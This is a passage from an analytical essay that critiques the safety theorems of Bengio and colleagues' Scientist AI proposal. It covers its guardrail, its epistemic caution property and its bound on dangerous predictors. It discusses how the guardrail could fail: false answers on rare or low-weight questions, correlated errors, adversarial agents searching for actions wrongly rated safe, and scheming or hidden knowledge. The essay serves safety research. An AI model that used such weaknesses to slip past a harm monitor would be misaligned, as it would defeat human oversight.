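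This changes what counts as the outcome in the loss. A language model trained on texts about a penny dropped from the Empire State Building estimates how often those texts continue with "kill". The Predictor would receive each text as someone's assertion and treat the statement that the penny kills as a separate, unobserved variable that helps explain why people assert it.

The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating a prior on the data. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.5, and a newspaper would print it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. If the newspaper prints the claim, the posterior is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. The full target consists of a posterior for every statement the Predictor can be asked about, calculated from a prior over causal models of the world that favors models with shorter descriptions.

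Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero for the posterior and positive for every other predictor. This requirement is the counterpart of strict propriety, and the objective behaves like the excess loss, with no entropy floor to subtract. They don't give a formula for the objective. The exact posterior takes too much computation to calculate, so nobody can check a report against it directly. The posterior can also be wrong. Bengio and colleagues call a report honest if it follows from the prior and the data alone, so an honest report can be false if the data are poor.

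The posterior is close to the kind of optimum that Finnveden rejected, because it combines a prior that favors short descriptions with a finite dataset. Bengio and colleagues reply that the posterior can include hypotheses about malicious agents without itself being one. They say that if such a hypothesis dominated, questioning the Predictor would reveal it, and the harm it predicts would make the system more cautious. That is a good answer if the hypothesis predicts the harm, but it is much weaker against Finnveden's worry that a hypothesis could predict the training data well and then give false answers about harm. The safety theorem can't detect this case, because it uses the posterior's own probabilities to measure danger. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior identifies the relevant hazards.

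### What convergence would secure

Training can fail to get near a minimizer even when that minimizer is unique. Bengio and colleagues assume that as training continues, the share of questions asked after deployment on which the Predictor differs from the posterior by more than δ goes to zero, with δ itself shrinking to zero. This assumes that the model class can approximate the target arbitrarily closely on nearly all such questions, and that the optimizer finds a predictor that does so.

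The paper uses this assumption to prove a property called epistemic caution, which limits confident errors. For a chosen level ρ, the Predictor fails on a question if it reports less than ρ/2 when the posterior is above ρ, or more than 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior is below 1 − ρ. For example, with ρ = 0.1, reporting 0.96 is a failure if the posterior is 0.85. Every failure is an error of more than ρ/2. Once δ falls below ρ/2, the assumption makes such errors increasingly rare, so the share of failures goes to zero. The proof is correct but adds little to what the assumption already states.

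Epistemic caution can be stricter than calibration. In the earlier example, a network that could only check divisibility by 3, 5 and 7 gave each remaining large odd number a 0.019 probability of being prime. That report is calibrated, but the posterior for an actual prime is 1, because whether a number is prime follows from the rules of arithmetic. At ρ = 0.1 the network therefore fails the epistemic caution condition on every prime among these numbers. It can avoid this only by computing more or by reporting at least 0.05 for all of them, and those higher reports would be uncalibrated. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring how much error comes from limited computation to future work.

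They do explain how to allow for such error once its size is known. If a system may act only when the posterior probability of harm is below 0.01, and the Predictor's error is at most 0.004, the system should act only on reports below 0.006. If the error could be 0.02, no report would be low enough, and the system would always have to abstain. They respond to the objection that exact Bayesian inference is impossible by saying that their accuracy claims hold in the limit of enough data and computation, and that a system short of that limit should use wide margins and abstain when it is uncertain. This advice is sensible, but setting the margin requires knowing the size of the error, which nobody has measured.

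The margin also holds only for most questions. If the error exceeds 0.004 on at most one deployment question in a thousand, and truly dangerous questions are equally rare, the Predictor could be wrong about all of them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee allows overconfidence on rare questions. Such questions stop being rare if an untrusted agent searches for actions that the Predictor wrongly rates as safe. The paper excludes adversarial questions from its scope.

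### A bound on dangerous predictors

Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a harmful event if the system releases the answer and if it stays silent. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α, the system withholds it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that the steps would work, but a 30 percent chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer.

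The guardrail works in log-odds, so a tiny error in probability can matter a lot. If releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from 0.0001 to 0.001, the log-odds rise by about 2.3. A Predictor that reports 0.0001 whether or not the answer is released is off by at most 0.0009, but it misses the tenfold increase. At ρ = 0.02, this error doesn't count as a failure of epistemic caution.

Even for a predictor at the exact minimum, the safety argument needs a further assumption. Suppose α is 0.01 and the system releases a thousand answers, each raising the log-odds of harm by just under that amount. If the effects add up, the odds of harm grow by a factor of about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume that when the guardrail uses the posterior, the total increase stays within a chosen bound. Under that assumption, a predictor that converges to the posterior becomes safe in the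 limit.

Their main theorem tries to extend this to every step of training. It calls a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than the limit, compared with never answering. It then groups predictors by their loss and says

probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ R × C.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any loss level among randomly initialized networks. C is the enrichment, the largest factor by which training multiplies that share at any level. All the numbers in this example are invented:

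| Loss level | Dangerous at initialization, per million | Dangerous after training, per million | Enrichment | Share of training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10% |
| Middle | 4 | 12 | 3 | 30% |
| Low | 2 | 20 | 10 | 60% |

Here R is 4 per million and C is 10, so the bound is 40 per million. The actual probability, averaged over the last column, is about 16 per million. The bound holds because, at each level, the share at initialization is at most R and the share after training is at most C times that. The share after training is therefore at most C × R at every level, and so is the average over levels.

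The bound can also be uninformative. Suppose training raises the dangerous share at the low level from 2 per million to one half. Then C is 250,000 and R × C is 1, so the theorem shows only that the probability is at most 1. The actual probability is about 0.3. Dangerous predictors can be extremely rare among random networks but common among trained ones, so the safety argument depends on whether training favors them.

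Using the largest share at any level causes another problem. An untrained network with logits near zero gives every event a probability near one half. The guardrail in the theorem compares two probabilities, and if both are near one half, it finds almost no increase and blocks nothing. Bengio and colleagues expect such a network to err on the safe side, and they would be right if the guardrail blocked everything with a harm probability above a small fixed threshold. Blocking nothing does little harm while the system releases only the network's own uninformative answers. But Bengio and colleagues also apply their argument to a Predictor that screens a chatbot's replies, and if the chatbot is harmful, nearly every untrained network is dangerous in that role. R is then close to 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, even for training runs that end at a much lower loss. A sharper version in the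 paper's appendix avoids this by weighting each loss level by how often training is at that level.

The theorem and the results around it rest on a mixture of proofs and assumptions:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior is the objective's only minimizer | Required of any design |
| The Predictor converges to the posterior on deployment questions | Assumed |
| The Predictor becomes epistemically cautious | Proved, given convergence |
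| The posterior keeps total harm within the limit | Assumed |
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every loss level | Argued informally, with a proof for an idealized case |
| Training enriches them only slightly | Argued informally |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most R × C | Proved, given a finite C |

Bengio and colleagues say that neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. R is especially hard to estimate at low loss, because random networks almost never perform as well as trained ones. They suggest borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics, or deliberately searching for dangerous predictors at a given loss level. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though a search that found none would not confirm it.

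### Rare questions and coordinated errors

Bengio and colleagues argue that a harmful plan would need many false answers that fit together, and that the constraints that make the Predictor accurate also penalize such deception. But as with the rare inputs discussed earlier, false answers add little to the average loss if the questions have little weight in it.

One reply is to require the objective to give questions about the harmful event at least a fixed share of the weight, as Bengio and colleagues do. Suppose that share is 10 percent and the average squared distance from the posterior is 0.0004 overall. The average squared distance on these questions is then at most 0.004, which limits their average error to 0.063. This is an improvement, but the limit applies only to the average over all these questions. If one particular plan involves only a thousandth of them, its questions carry 0.0001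 of the total weight, and the overall loss is again compatible with every answer about that plan being completely wrong.

They also argue that few predictors at a given loss make errors in just the places that a harmful plan needs. They prove this for an idealized case in which all error patterns that add the same amount to the loss are equally likely. If there are a million equally weighted questions with a typical error of 0.02, and harm requires a typical error of 0.2 on 100 particular questions, then those 100 questions must account for 1 percent of the total squared error, a hundred times their expected share. (These numbers are also invented.) The bound implies that fewer than one error pattern in 10^7,800 does this.

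But suppose those 100 questions carry a hundredth of the usual weight. An error of 0.2 on one of them adds only as much to the loss as an error of 0.02 elsewhere, so errors of 0.2 are typical for them at this loss level. The bound then gives no information. Bengio and colleagues concede in their appendix that the rarity can disappear if the harmful errors lie in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Errors on rarely asked questions lie in such directions, so the rarity argument depends on the extra weight on safety questions.

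All the errors would still have to understate the harm. If each independently had an even chance of doing so, 100 errors would all understate it about once in 10^30 cases. In the paper's chatbot example, a plan needs 10,000 wrongly approved replies, 100 for each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, one predictor in 10^20,000 makes them all. Bengio and colleagues present this figure as an illustration of scale and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

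Errors in real networks can be far from independent, because a network uses the same weights for every input. In the earlier logic test, Qwen3-0.6B's bias toward YES made it wrong about every invalid conclusion. A uniform shift of that kind would cancel in the guardrail, which subtracts one logit from another. But a single fault that made the network respond too weakly to what the system releases would cause it to understate every increase in harm.

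The paper's best reason to expect a larger loss from a false answer about a rare danger is how the Predictor is supposed to reason. A second model, the Explainer, proposes statements that bear on a question, such as the steps of an argument. The Predictor gives each a probability, and the system averages over them to get its answer. The same statements also help to explain other data, so a false answer about a rare danger would have to fit with answers about common matters, or the inconsistency would raise the loss there too. How much this adds to the loss depends on how strictly training enforces consistency, which the paper doesn't measure.

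### Why training might favor the wrong errors

To keep C small, Bengio and colleagues forbid training from using the consequences of the Predictor's answers. No update and no choice between saved versions of the network may depend on what happens, or might happen, after deployment. Training therefore has no direct signal favoring dangerous predictors. They also state this rule as a symmetry, in which training must treat alike any futures that the prior can't tell apart, and prove that the posterior has the same symmetry.

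The symmetry rules out some kinds of steering and permits others. In one example, a number moves left or right along a line, and the Predictor's reports influence each step. The two directions are mirror images, so a Predictor with the symmetry can't push the number toward 5 from both sides, but it can push the number toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

Training can favor certain errors even without a signal about consequences. Izzo found shared reports in retrained copies of the larger Pythia models, which suggests that separate training runs can make the same errors rather than random ones. If a shared error affected a prediction that the guardrail relies on, most runs would be dangerous and C would be enormous. Bengio and colleagues accept that training may favor particular predictors, but they assume that those predictors are unlikely to be the dangerous ones. They propose testing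 whether quantities that the optimizer uses, such as gradients, predict which networks belong to a stand-in for the dangerous group.

### Hidden knowledge and experiments

Epistemic caution concerns only the Predictor's answers. Bengio and colleagues say that a cautious Predictor might still contain knowledge, for example in its hidden layers, that its answers leave out. Alignment researchers call the problem of getting such knowledge into a model's answers "eliciting latent knowledge." The Explainer addresses it in part by putting the reasoning into statements that people can read and question. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is not fully solved and that beliefs that can't be put into words could remain hidden.

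They argue that their guarantee doesn't need a full solution, because a hidden optimizer would either show up in the explanations or have to keep giving false answers in a pattern that the theorem makes unlikely. The claim that this pattern is unlikely is only as strong as the evidence that R and C are small. In its plain-language account, LawZero goes further than the theorem by saying that this training "does not produce a schemer", though it adds that the assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing.

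*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* criticizes the wider proposal, arguing that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons and that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as AI agents.

Cost makes the design hard to test at full scale. Wiblin, summarizing an interview with Bengio, writes that LawZero has raised about $35 million and that training a full-scale model from scratch would be expensive. A cheaper experiment would fine-tune an existing language model on the new objective and data. Bengio and colleagues say this could provide evidence about safety and accuracy, although their own design doesn't start from such a model. The experiment would not measure R for their design, because R is a share of randomly initialized networks, while a language model has already learned to imitate people, including people who deceive.
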